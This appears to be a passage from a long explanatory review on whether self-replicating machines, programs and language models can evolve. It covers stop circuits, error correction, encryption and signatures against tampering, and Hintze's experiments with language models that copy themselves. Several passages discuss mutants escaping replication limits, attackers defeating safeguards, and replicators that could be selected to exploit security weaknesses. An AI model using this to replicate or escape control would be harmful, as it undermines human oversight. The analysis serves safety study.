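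The objection shows that a population can become dangerous without evolving complex features. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's main claim, which is about how evolution builds such features. The 2s formula does not apply here because it assumes a small advantage, whereas the mutant reproduces and its competitors do not. Its line will therefore almost certainly survive unless something destroys it. If enough material is left, its descendants could match the original 10³⁰ machines in another 28 hours.

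The same comment gives an example that needs no mutation. If colonizers spread through space and one rare type expands faster than the rest, it will eventually dominate the frontier. Selection can continue even if older colonies don't die, because the frontier always has fresh material.

The chance that miscopying disables a stop circuit depends on the population size and on how many different errors would disable it. Suppose that flipping any one of 1,000 bits in the 10¹³-bit description would do so. Among 10³⁰ copies, there would be about one such mutant on average with U at 10⁻²⁰, and about 100 million with U at 10⁻¹². A population of a trillion machines with U at 10⁻¹² would have about a one-in-ten-billion chance of producing any.

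Engineers can reduce this risk the way doctors reduce drug resistance in HIV, by making escape depend on several mutations. If each machine had two separate stop circuits, either of which could halt it, a runaway mutant would need an error in both. With U at 10⁻²⁰, the expected number of runaway mutants among 10³⁰ machines falls from about one to about 10⁻²⁸, even counting lines that lose one circuit and later lose the other. This assumes that no single error can disable both circuits, such as one in a part of the description that both depend on.

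## Physical replicators and designs meant to prevent evolution

A self-replicating machine has to build a new body as well as copy the file that describes it. It builds the body with tools that wear out and may have faults. If a faulty tool makes a faulty tool for the next machine, the population can get worse even while every bit of the file stays correct.

### How faults in the body pass to offspring

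Cells face the same problem. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves, so an inaccurate ribosome builds inaccurate ribosomes. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) summarizes biologists' models of this process. Below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an *error catastrophe*. Above it, the error rate settles at a steady level, and living cells normally stay in this range. Eigen's error threshold is different because it concerns errors in the description.

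A simple equation gives both outcomes. Suppose a machine makes a guide rail for its offspring, and let e be the rail's error in micrometres. Building adds a new error, a, and passes on a fraction, b, of the error in the parent's own rail:

offspring's e = a + b × (parent's e).

If b is below 1, the error levels off at a/(1 − b), which is 2 micrometres when a is 1 micrometre and b is 0.5. With the same a, the error grows by a micrometre every generation if b is exactly 1. If b is 1.1, the rail is more than a millimetre out after 50 generations.

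The value of b depends on how the machine sets the size of the new part. If it traces the new rail from its own, it passes on the whole fault, and b is 1. If it reads the length from the description and measures the rail accurately, b is close to 0, and each new body has only the errors made in building it.

But a measuring tool is also a part, and if each machine copies its ruler from its parent's, the ruler's errors build up even though the description gives the right length. To prevent this, the machine needs a standard that it can make afresh. For example, the description could give lengths in wavelengths of the light that a certain kind of atom emits, since all atoms of that kind are identical. Until 2019, metrologists defined the kilogram by a single metal cylinder, and over a century its official copies drifted from it by about 50 micrograms. They now define it by a constant of nature,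 so a laboratory can recreate the standard from written instructions.

Some standards can be made without copying a reference. For example, toolmakers can produce flat plates by grinding three plates against one another in pairs, turning them as they go. Two plates can fit together if one is domed and the other hollow, but three can fit in every pairing only if all are flat.

*Constructor theory of life* argues that an accurate self-reproducer needs a recipe containing all the knowledge of how to build it, except for steps that happen spontaneously in nature. A machine that inherits a ruler instead of building one from its recipe does not meet this requirement, because the recipe does not specify the ruler's length.

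### Kowald's interstellar probes

Kowald offers error catastrophe as a possible explanation for why nobody has found another civilization's probe in the solar system. Even at 1% of the speed of light, probes that copied themselves at each star could reach the whole galaxy in a few million years. He suggests that copying errors build up until the probes fail, before any of them get here.

He starts from the fact that no machine cuts, welds or weighs with perfect accuracy. In his model, a probe's functional status, S, falls by a fixed proportion each generation, so that after n generations

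S = q^n,

where q is a quality factor below 1. Worse probes take longer to copy themselves, and below a critical status, S_d, they cannot do so at all. The time to make a copy is

T = k / (S − S_d),

where k sets the overall speed. Kowald uses a 5% loss per generation (q = 0.95), a critical status of 10% and a k of 425, which makes the first copying time 500 years. The stars are 5 light-years apart, and each journey takes another 500 years.

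| Generation | Functional status | Years to make a copy | Distance in light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 | 50 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,600 | 100 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 | 150 |
| 40 | 13% | 15,000 | 200 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 | 220 |

The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. They never reach 225 light-years, a distance they would have covered in 45,000 years without the decline.

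Better engineering could prevent this, so Kowald also has to explain why no civilization would do so. His first reason is lifespan. He guesses that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most, even if they abolish ageing. A probe needs 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away, so its builders would have little interest in distant stars.

His second reason is that resources are finite. Greater accuracy takes more time, because it means rejecting more parts and building more machines for quality control. Very low accuracy also slows copying, because badly made equipment works inefficiently. Copying is fastest at an accuracy between these extremes. Kowald argues that this optimum is below the level needed to avoid an error catastrophe, and that builders in a hurry will choose a design near it. The galaxy might then contain many civilizations, each surrounded by a small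 sphere of failing probes.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula S = q^n assumes that every probe inherits all of its parent's decline and adds more, so it predicts collapse for any q below 1, however close. Kowald acknowledges this and presents the model as an illustration of an error catastrophe, so the model is not evidence that one would happen.

Even within the model, the range depends heavily on q. If each generation lost 0.01% of its function instead of 5%, the probes would last about 23,000 generations and could travel 115,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy. Crossing 100,000 light-years would take them about 60 million years, still short compared with the galaxy's age.

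A bigger weakness in Kowald's argument about the best design is that it treats accuracy as a single quantity. In the guide-rail equation, a measures how roughly a machine builds and b measures how much of its parent's error it passes on. A designer can accept a large a to save time, and the error still levels off as long as b is below 1. A regenerated standard keeps b low without requiring every part to be precise. Kowald notes that quality checks need machines that the probe must also build. This adds work, but he gives no figures showing that it outweighs the delay caused by bad tools.

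Kowald's explanation must also hold for every civilization, since one exception could fill the galaxy. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, suggests that some civilizations may consist of computers, which might be willing to wait much longer than Kowald's biological engineers. Kowald has not shown that good designers would accept error catastrophe, though it is plausible in a carelessly designed machine.

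### Robotic blocks that copied a pattern

Another way to stop small faults from building up is to use parts of a few distinct types. In a wall of red and blue bricks, a slightly crooked red brick is still red. Someone copying the wall can use a straight red brick in its place, so the pattern survives even though no brick is perfect.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a physical replicator that works in this way. *Growing Machines* (Griffith, 2004) describes square blocks, 5 centimetres across, that floated on an air table while jets of air knocked them about. Each had a small processor, a battery, latches, and coils for exchanging messages with its neighbours. The blocks were mechanically alike, but their programs labelled them green or yellow.

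The experiment began with about 40 blocks, five of them joined in a string ordered green, green, yellow, yellow, green, and the rest loose. *Self-replicating (macro-)bots* describes two steps in the copying process, recognition and error correction. Blocks that collided in the right position latched together. According to Live Science's *New 'Biological' Robots Build Themselves*, each block checked its neighbour's colour and let go if the sequence was wrong. Griffith and colleagues stopped the run after three copies and published the work in *Nature* in 2005.

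The messages between blocks also needed protection. Each 12-bit message had seven data bits, four bits with fixed values and one parity bit. A block accepted a message only after receiving it twice in a row.

To see what the checking achieved, Griffith ran some blocks without batteries, so that they stuck to whatever they hit. They formed irregular clumps with gaps inside, and no two clumps were the same. Blocks programmed to attach only at the correct place built clusters without gaps, but more slowly. Programs that also checked colour took almost exactly twice as long as those that did not. Accuracy took time, as it does in cellular proofreading, because the blocks had to wait for the right partner.

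*Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) explains that correct strings should multiply exponentially, since each copy can serve as a pattern for more. Griffith's experiment showed signs of this, but ran out of blocks too soon to confirm it. It was also too small to show how accurate the copying was. Three copies require 15 correct placements, which a process with a 10% error rate per block would achieve about a fifth of the time.

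The strings copied only the order of the blocks. People made, programmed, charged and repaired the blocks, so a worn latch could not produce another worn latch. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* points out that assembling ready-made parts is only one stage of self-construction. The MIT blocks show that physical machines can correct errors in a pattern, but they do not test Kowald's claim about machines that make their own tools.

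Designers can use the same kind of error correction to help evolution. *Self-replication and evolution of DNA crystals* (2005) proposes a replicator made of small DNA tiles, in which each layer of a crystal copies the pattern below it. Breaking the crystal produces more surfaces to copy from. The crystals must copy accurately for selection to work on them, so the paper describes how to lower the error rate as far as necessary. Engineers who want to prevent evolution need to lower the error rate much further, or ensure that faulty copies cannot reproduce.

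### Making every copying error fatal

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* describes a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, for preventing nanomachines from evolving. Each nanomachine would store its instructions in encrypted form and decode them before building anything. Changing a single stored bit would scramble the whole decoded text. With many ordinary encryption methods, such a change would alter only one bit of the decoded text or garble a short block, so designers would need a method that mixes the entire file.

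With encrypted instructions, copying errors would be as common as before, but a machine that inherited one would have meaningless instructions and could not reproduce. Working machines would therefore have no heritable variation for selection to act on. As in von Neumann's scheme, a building error could damage one offspring but would not alter the description.

The physicist Frank Tipler similarly suggested designing interstellar probes so that any mutant would be stillborn. As Wiley recounts, he did so before Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no wise civilization would release such probes, because a mutant might multiply like a cancer until it had consumed the galaxy. Wiley adds that a simple checksum might be enough to stop mutants. But a checksum needs a separate part that keeps a faulty machine from starting, and that part can fail, whereas encryption makes a faulty file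 useless even if nothing checks it.

Wiley also compares the roughly 100 billion replications needed to explore the galaxy, one for each star, with the roughly 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a human lifetime. He concludes that the whole mission should have about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even without better engineering. This assumes that a replicating probe is no more likely to go wrong than a dividing cell, which is disputed.

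*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) compares stillbirth to the way cells destroy themselves when they cannot repair their DNA, and notes that this sometimes fails. The paper also considers probes that start to consume other probes, and recommends keeping a probe's search for raw materials independent of its ability to recognize its own kind. If the two are linked, one mutation is more likely to affect both, just as a fault in a shared part can disable two stop circuits.

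### Assembly faults that behave like prions

Encrypting a machine's instructions does not protect its body from inherited assembly faults. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. He imagines a robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom when building the next machine's arm. The new arm has the same defect and leaves out the same atom, so later machines inherit the fault even though the instructions never change.

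He thinks such faults would have little effect on evolution because they would hardly change how fast a machine reproduces. In his example, a normal machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, while the altered one takes 999.99999 seconds because it has one atom fewer to place, an advantage of one part in 100 million. The altered type would need about 70 million generations, or 2,200 years, to double in number relative to the others. Over 100 doublings, enough to turn one machine into 10³⁰, its relative numbers would grow by less than one part in a million.

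The argument works well for faults of that size, but some faults could matter much more. For example, a missing atom might stop an arm from installing a working stop circuit. To be inherited, such a fault would have to reproduce itself in the next arm and leave the rest of the machine working. That makes it unlikely, but a missing atom's small average effect on speed does not rule it out.

Another weakness of larger machines is that their sizes can vary continuously. Suppose each machine uses its own arm as a ruler. If one arm comes out 1% short, everything it builds will be 1% smaller in every direction and need about 3% less material. If smaller machines copy themselves faster, selection will favour them, and later errors could shrink them further. The population would evolve without any change in its description until the parts became too small to work. Measuring against a regenerated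 standard would prevent this because differences in size would no longer be inherited.

### Designs with little room for improvement

Another approach allows copying errors but makes them unlikely to produce anything better. Freitas and Merkle call this design for nonevolvability. They point out that von Neumann wanted his machines to be able to become more complicated, so some features of his scheme are undesirable in a machine meant to stay the same.

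The form of a machine's description can affect how readily the machine evolves. Von Neumann preferred a recipe, which lists the steps of construction, to a blueprint, which lists the parts and their positions. An error in an early step of a recipe may alter the whole machine, while an error in a late step may change only a detail. Biologists consider this range of effects useful for evolution, so Freitas and Merkle suggest blueprints for machines that should not evolve.

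They also suggest giving up universal construction, the ability to build any machine from a suitable description. A replicator that can build only itself has fewer ways to turn a changed description into a different working machine. They quote Drexler's view that mechanical replicators are brittle compared with organisms, and that building one that could evolve would be a separate and difficult task.

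Design choices meant to prevent evolution mainly weaken differential fitness, since few changes would help a machine reproduce. They don't stop variation from arising, and even a blueprint can lose the part that limits replication. They may also conflict with reliability. Engineers often add spare parts so that a machine keeps working after damage, but the spares also let it survive some errors in its description, which can then pass to its offspring.

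In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben cite evidence from Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves. In some cases, every possible mutation to a program prevented it from replicating further. Ellery and Eiben suggest that engineers might design physical machines with the same property, though neither they nor Freitas and Merkle report building one.

### Ellery and Eiben's lunar replicators

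Ellery and Eiben describe a more specific machine that would build copies of itself on the Moon from local materials, using 3D printers, electric motors and vacuum-tube computers. With two offspring per machine over 13 generations, the population would reach about two million. They propose several layers of protection because any single layer might fail.

To prevent copying errors, the replicators would store perhaps five copies of each instruction and take a majority vote. They would also use error correction like that in spacecraft communications, which applies two codes in succession. In a common version, one code groups the data into 8-bit symbols, so a short burst of errors affects only one or two symbols, and it can correct 16 wrong symbols in every 255. The other code adds one redundant bit for each bit it protects. Together, the two codes make the stored file about 2.3 times as long.

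Error correction reduces the supply of new heritable variation. Ellery and Eiben say that spacecraft routinely achieve one error in 10⁹ bits and that one in 10¹⁵ would be desirable. At the lower rate, two million machines, each with a description of 10⁹ bits, would include about two faulty copies. With the 10¹³-bit file of the earlier examples, there would be about 20,000, so a longer description would need a stronger code. Citing the MIT work, Ellery and Eiben argue that this is practical because the resources needed for correction grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially.

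Other safeguards limit reproduction itself. The machines would need salt from Earth and metals from asteroid material supplied by a central mine on the Moon, and people could cut off either supply. A mutant that didn't need salt would escape the first limit, but it would need several new processes at once, because salt is used to make magnets, silicone and glass. A third proposal, to build all the machines in one central factory, would give people the most control. Ellery and Eiben reject it as impractical because the machines could no longer multiply exponentially.

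The design would also fix the settings of the machines' neural networks so that the machines could not learn. But these networks are analogue circuits, and each needs some adjustment because of small differences in manufacture. Fixed settings would keep the machines' behaviour predictable but prevent them from compensating for faults in their bodies.

In a later paper, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) points out that only error correction would suit interstellar probes, because they cannot depend on central supplies. He also considers adding a counter, modelled on telomeres, that stops a line of machines from replicating after a set number of generations. Telomeres are the end sections of chromosomes. They shorten when most human cells divide, which limits those cells to about 50 divisions.

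A counter leaves selection too few generations to have much effect. In 13 generations, even a type with a 10% advantage becomes only about 3.5 times as common relative to the others. But Ellery finds that counting mechanisms are vulnerable to runaway growth like that of cancer, where cells rebuild their telomeres and continue to divide. A counter is also harder to protect than the rest of the description because it must change in every generation, so a machine cannot check it against the founder's hash.

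### Deliberate changes and lost adaptation

All these designs guard against accidents, and Wiley explicitly leaves out the case where someone releases a dangerous probe on purpose. Encryption offers little protection against this. Each machine must be able to decode its own instructions, so a person who captures one may be able to extract the key, edit the file and encrypt it again. Error correction would then preserve the edit as reliably as it did the original. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay worries about a similar case, in which a computer virus takes over the software that runs the machines' factories.

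A digital signature would be safer. The designer would sign the description with a secret key, and the machines would carry only the public key needed to verify the signature. A forger who captured a machine would not find the secret key in it. But someone able to build a new machine could leave out the verification.

Preventing evolution also prevents any useful changes it might have produced. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* raises the possibility that mutation and selection could greatly improve probes over many generations. Machines that cannot evolve or learn would depend on their designers when conditions changed, and a probe 200 light-years away would wait 400 years for a reply. Designers could let distant machines accept updates, but an attacker might then send malicious ones.

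Ellery and Eiben discuss a compromise in which people would let machines vary but control which ones reproduce. In Eiben's EvoSphere scheme, robots' descriptions can recombine freely, but a single centre builds all the bodies, and people can shut it down. If they did, the existing robots would keep working but would not produce more. Ellery and Eiben doubt that people could fully control even moderated evolution, and they consider partial control more dangerous than none because it gives a false sense of safety.

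## Experiments with programs and language models that copy themselves

Computers copy data so accurately that self-replicating programs would barely evolve unless researchers added errors on purpose. Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in the early 1990s, and Avida, which followed in 1994, add them by changing copied instructions at random, at a rate the experimenter chooses. *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?*, for example, used a rate of 0.75 miscopied instructions per offspring, more than 800 times the per-copy error rate of *E. coli*.

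### Survival of the flattest

At high error rates, a program that copies itself slowly can beat a faster one if errors damage it less often. Wilke and colleagues tested this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). They started 40 pairs of populations from 40 different ancestors, and gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the two populations evolved programs with clearly different replication speeds. The researchers then had these programs compete at a range of mutation rates. SpaceDaily reported that the slower program won in every pair once the mutation rate was high enough.

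The name "survival of the flattest" comes from picturing fitness as a landscape, where each point is a possible program and the height of the point is the program's fitness. The fast programs were on steep peaks, where most errors sharply reduce fitness, and the slow ones were on flatter ground.

Suppose a fast program makes 1.5 times as many copies as a slow one, but 90% of copying errors are fatal to it, compared with 50% for the slow one. If U is the average number of errors per copy, the ratio of fast to slow working copies is 1.5e^(−0.9U) to e^(−0.5U). The two programs leave equal numbers of working copies when U is about 1, and the slow program leaves more when U is higher. In a machine with a U of 10⁻¹², errors are so rare that tolerating them brings almost no advantage, and selection would favour the faster program.

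### Selection against mutation

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, asked whether selection would find the best mutation rate for adaptation. In their version of Avida, each program has 100 instructions and copies them one at a time. Its offspring replaces a random member of a population of 3,600. Programs can also perform logic operations on strings of bits, and each rewarded operation doubles a program's speed.

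Researchers first ran 50 populations at each of 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 per copy, for about 15,000 generations. Populations did best at about 4.6 mutations per copy, typically becoming more than 10¹⁴ times as fit as their ancestor. Such large gains are possible because the doublings in speed multiply together.

In further runs, each program inherited its parent's mutation rate, with small random changes. When the rate started at 10, it fell past 4.6 and kept falling, and the populations ended up only about 40,000 times as fit as their ancestor. When it started at 0.001, it rose for a while but stayed more than 100 times too low, and the populations ended up only about 17 times as fit.

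Selection favors low mutation rates because harmful mutations reduce fitness at once, while helpful ones may take many generations to appear. Clune and colleagues had programs that never mutated, and so could never improve, compete against otherwise identical programs that mutated at the best rate. The non-mutating programs eliminated the others within 40 generations in all 50 trials.

How close evolved mutation rates come to the best rate depends on how hard it is to reach the next improvement. In a simplified system with ten-letter programs, rates evolved close to the best one when small changes led directly to fitter programs, but fell far too low when programs had to pass through several unfit forms first. In one set of contests, programs with the best rate competed with programs that mutated a quarter as often. The best-rate programs took over in 149 of 250 runs when every program still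 had to pass through the unfit forms, but in 242 when one best-rate program started beyond them.

Accurate copying carried no penalty in these experiments, and the populations were large enough to keep drift weak, so the two lower limits that biologists propose for organisms' error rates were low or absent. The evolving error rates still could not reach zero, because each change multiplied the parent's rate by a random factor.

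### Replicators that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida start with a human-written replicator. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. In every round, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random. The computer then paired the programs, joined each pair into one 64-byte string, ran it, and split the result into two new programs. A program reproduced if running its code happened to copy its bytes over its partner's.

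The researchers divided the programs among 32 grids and gave the programs in each grid a polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n. Programs that got the answer right interacted more often, but they still had to copy themselves.

The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell. A more compact type later took over, using an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. It could replicate with as few as four bytes of working code, so most single-byte errors fell outside its copying code. This type still took over when there were no tasks to solve, but more slowly. Selection can therefore favour tolerance of errors as well as fewer errors.

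For comparison, Cicala and colleagues replaced the evolved copying with a built-in operation that made exact copies, and kept the random mutations. These populations solved quadratic tasks in over 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50–60% when programs had to copy themselves. For cubic tasks, the rates were 21–31% with the built-in copier and 4–7% without it. Exact copying does not prevent adaptation if mutations have another source. But the built-in copier also left all 32 bytes free for calculation, so accurate copying may explain little of the gain.

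The researchers also varied the mutation rate in both systems and measured how many different evolutionary routes led to each solution. They found more variety in these routes among the self-copying programs at every rate they tried. These results do not show which rate produces the fastest adaptation.

Without exchange between the grids, populations solved only linear tasks. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy tasks could spread and become starting points for harder ones.

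### Language models retrained from a description

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways a language model could reproduce. The simplest is to copy the file of its weights (parameters). This produces an exact copy with no variation, so Hintze looked for methods that would allow evolution.

In one method, the model's description is a short text that is both a program and training data. Reproduction takes three steps:

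1. The surrounding system runs the text as a program, which creates a new model.
2. The program trains the new model to reproduce the text when it receives a fixed prompt.
3. The system gives the trained model that prompt and records its output as the offspring's description.

The text has the same two uses as the description in von Neumann's machine. Errors enter at the last step, when the system picks each next byte at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, so even a well-trained model occasionally produces a wrong byte.

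The first description was 1,791 bytes long, and its model had about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. If errors were independent, U would be about 0.33 errors per copy, or one wrong byte in 5,400. The other 17 offspring could not reproduce, because almost any change to the code broke it. Hintze then added about 1,000 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One offspring had an altered word in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

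To produce variation that selection could act on, Hintze wrote a version that copying errors could change without breaking it. It calculated its training settings by adding up numbers on 48 lines, and skipped any line it couldn't read. Damage to a line therefore shifted a setting slightly. The starting version trained so slowly that only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

Hintze let 100 of these replicators compete. Each could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation, some for its own training and one trillion for each offspring. The system then drew the next generation at random from all the offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Assuming errors were independent, the average number of errors per copy (U) had fallen from 2.9 to 0.08, close to that of an RNA virus.

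Two mutations account for this improvement, and all 88 working replicators in the last generation had inherited both. Each mutation merged two lines of settings, which disabled both lines. One made the model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. The population nearly died out before the mutations spread, with only 7 to 12 of its 100 members able to reproduce in generations 1 to 3. This result comes from a single population, so it shows that selection can improve copying but not how reliably it does so.

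An earlier population died out. Its system chose parents according to how little compute they used in training, whether or not their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots, and none of its offspring could replicate.

### Making sampling errors disappear

Hintze argues that a model that reproduces by retraining and sampling cannot avoid errors, because it works with probabilities. But some descriptions in the same study nearly avoid them. When Hintze asked other language models to write self-replicating descriptions, five leading models and two smaller open ones succeeded.

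The description from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol trains its model until every correct byte has a probability of at least 97.5%. It then multiplies the model's output scores by 16, which raises the odds on each correct byte to the sixteenth power, so odds of 39 to 1 become more than 10²⁵ to 1. Over the 3,513 bytes of this description, U would be below 10⁻²¹ if training reached its target, so hardware faults would probably cause most of the remaining errors. The description from Google's Gemini 4 Argon multiplies the scores by 20.

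A language model can therefore copy a short text almost perfectly even when the system samples its output at random. The error rates in the population experiment came from a deliberately poor starting design.

### What a lineage keeps

Hintze also followed three single lines of descent for longer, keeping only the best child at each step. This makes drift very strong, because the whole population immediately carries any change in the chosen child.

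One description contained a shortened version of a story by Ambrose Bierce. Selection favoured accurate copying that used few resources, but did not depend on the story. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and some of its words, and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. The deletions were probably not neutral, since a shorter text takes fewer resources to copy. Overall, the resources used per copy fell more than 20,000-fold.

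Another description contained 100 questions, such as what the capital of France is, and their answers. The first model answered all of them correctly. The selection rule did not reward correct answers. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the lines, and the model answered 84 questions correctly.

The third line's description included 64 letters that controlled a simple simulated agent, whose task was to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. To do this perfectly, the agent had to remember what it had seen. Hintze selected only for the score, which rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps.

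This line adapted quickly because its training program was designed to vary the 64 letters. Each copy changed about four of them, while 16 of every 20 offspring matched their parent exactly outside the 64 letters. The same search was about as fast without a language model. The line shows that a replicator can copy most of its description accurately and still evolve in a part that it varies by design.

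However, the unselected code did not stay intact. At step 2, a mutation roughly doubled the resources needed to make a copy. At step 97, another damaged the code that varied the letters, leaving it unable to produce three of the twelve possible letters. A design that limits variation to one part must also protect the code that enforces this limit.

### Copying and mutating the weights

Retraining a model in every generation takes a lot of computation. Another method avoids this by using the weights as the description. The model outputs a program that loads the parent's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. An error in the program's text can affect how it builds that offspring, but only changes to the weights are inherited.

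Hintze tested this with models of 10,761 weights. The program each model produced also contained a controller for the falling-block task, and models with better controllers had more offspring. The starting model got 50% of the trials right. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations:

| Chance of changing each weight | Changed weights expected per copy | Models still working at the end | Average score | Highest score of any population |
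|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | – | 57% | 65% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 75% | 57% | 68% |

At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, half of them by about generation 1,300, and at the next-highest rate, 12 did. Hintze calls this mutational meltdown. Most of the program's text was copying code, so mutations that altered the text usually damaged that code rather than improving the controller. Average scores stalled at 57–60%, far below the perfect score that the earlier line reached in 107 steps.

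Another 12 populations at the highest rate stopped changing. In nearly all their working models, the program contained the same two wrong characters, which turned the instruction for mutating weights into a comment. The program still copied the weights but no longer altered them. This happened independently in each population.

These non-mutators took over because their offspring all inherited working weights. If one in ten of a mutating model's offspring is too damaged to reproduce, an equally skilled non-mutator leaves about 11% more working offspring. By the 2s formula, a single non-mutator with that advantage has roughly a one-in-five chance of founding a lasting line, and its descendants could take over a population of 100 models in under 100 generations. A mutating model could compete only by improving its controller, which rarely happened. Once every copy had the same broken instruction,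 almost nothing could restore mutation.

Organisms cannot reach a zero error rate this way, because each improvement in a cell's copying accuracy brings a smaller advantage than the last. These programs had to add their own mutations, so a single change could stop all mutation at once. The advantage of doing so was large enough for selection to favour the change even in a small population.

Hintze then tried to prevent freezing by giving any model identical to its parent a fitness of zero. All 80 populations died out, either through meltdown or because too few offspring differed from their parents. The mutation rates help explain why. At the lowest rate, only about 3% of copies have any changed weight, so a population of 100 would have about three potential parents in each generation. At the highest rate, about two-thirds of copies differ, but the rule does not make their mutations any more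 useful, and most populations at that rate had melted down even without it.

Hintze leaves open whether a better design could avoid both outcomes. The results of the falling-block line suggest trying a design that mutates only the weights that affect the controller, if a designer could identify them.

### Teaching a child model

The models described so far stored little besides their own descriptions. To test a more realistic case, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model could not output a description long enough to hold that much text, so a child had to learn from its parent.

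The description in this experiment was a 14,258-byte program that collected text generated by the parent and trained a new model, the child, on it from random weights. The child learned to match the probabilities the parent gave to every possible next token. It also trained at intervals on the description itself. Hintze first had to train the parent to output the description, because models of this size could not write one.

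The child learned the description well. With two billion tokens of training text, 13 of 16 offspring descriptions worked and 11 were exact copies. Its other abilities were much weaker:

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Margin over guessing on seven standard tests | 100% | 36% |
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks that worked | 81% | 39% |
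| Attempts at hard programming tasks that worked | 34% | 0% |

The child was more likely to retain the facts that the parent was surest of. Rare knowledge is easily lost because the child learns only from what the parent writes. If the parent mentions something on average once per ten billion tokens, a sample of two billion has about an 82% chance of leaving it out. The child can still pick up some of it indirectly by matching the parent's probabilities, but if it doesn't, later generations cannot learn it from the child. Hintze cites earlier research in which models trained over many generations on other models' output lost rare material and eventually collapsed unless real data was added.

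This loss resembles genetic drift because chance removes rare items, but it does not come from errors in copying the description. Comparing hashes would not prevent it, since a child can have an exact copy of the description and still lack some of its parent's knowledge. Copying the weights directly would preserve that knowledge.

More training would help, but it is unclear how much. Hintze's fitted curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin on the standard tests, but a straight line fits the data equally well. The child trained on two billion tokens took about two days to make on a data-centre processor, or three on a high-end graphics card. Hintze estimates that making 100 children, each trained on ten billion tokens, would take about four and a half years on one such card.

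The experiment also did not establish a lineage that could keep reproducing. Hintze made one grandchild, using a description from a child trained on 800 million tokens. The grandchild was trained on only 100 million tokens, and none of the descriptions it wrote for its own offspring worked.

### How far the results apply

Hintze's manuscript is very recent and has a single author, who promises to release the code only on acceptance. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the experimental code and ran every experiment, while Hintze supervised and checked the results. The weights-as-description experiment has the strongest evidence, because it used 400 populations. The improvement in copying and the three long lines of descent each come from a single run.

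The replicators also depended on a system that ran their programs, supplied computing power and sampled their output. Hintze points out that viruses depend on their hosts in a similar way. This comparison supports calling the models replicators, but it does not show that they could obtain those resources outside the experiment.

The populations that evolved had models with at most tens of thousands of parameters, so their results may not carry over to large models, whose weights encode many abilities at once. Hintze considers small replicators a more immediate concern, and suggests that someone could already select them to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. Someone would still have to write the first replicator. The smallest model in the study that wrote a working replicator had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model that Hintze copied by teaching.

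## Inherited changes that are not copying errors

A line of machines can copy every file perfectly and still change from one generation to the next. Someone may edit a file before copying it, or a machine may learn something and pass it on. The transmission term of the Price equation includes these changes as well as copying errors, and the changes can be far more common than the errors. If copying makes 10⁻¹² errors per copy and developers retrain one copy in a thousand, retraining alters descriptions a billion times as often as miscopying.

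A *directed change* is a heritable change that a designer or the system itself makes on purpose. Other inherited changes are neither intended nor copying errors. For example, learning or retraining can unintentionally change a system's goals. Researchers call this *goal drift*, which is unrelated to genetic drift.

### How AI systems pass on changes

An AI model's description is mainly its weights. If the model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, the description also includes the prompt and stored notes that a new copy starts with. Developers and AI systems can change this description in several ways:

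| Source of change | What the successor inherits | Who chooses the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, adjusted by further training | A developer chooses the training data and aim |
| Merging | A mixture of weights from two or more parents | A developer chooses the parents and the method |
| Distillation | Behaviour learned from the parent's outputs | A developer chooses the parent and the questions, but not everything the child picks up |
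| Prompts and stored memory | The same weights with new instructions or records | A developer, a user or the agent itself |
| Redesign | Whatever the parent puts into the new program | The parent proposes a design, and people decide whether to run it |

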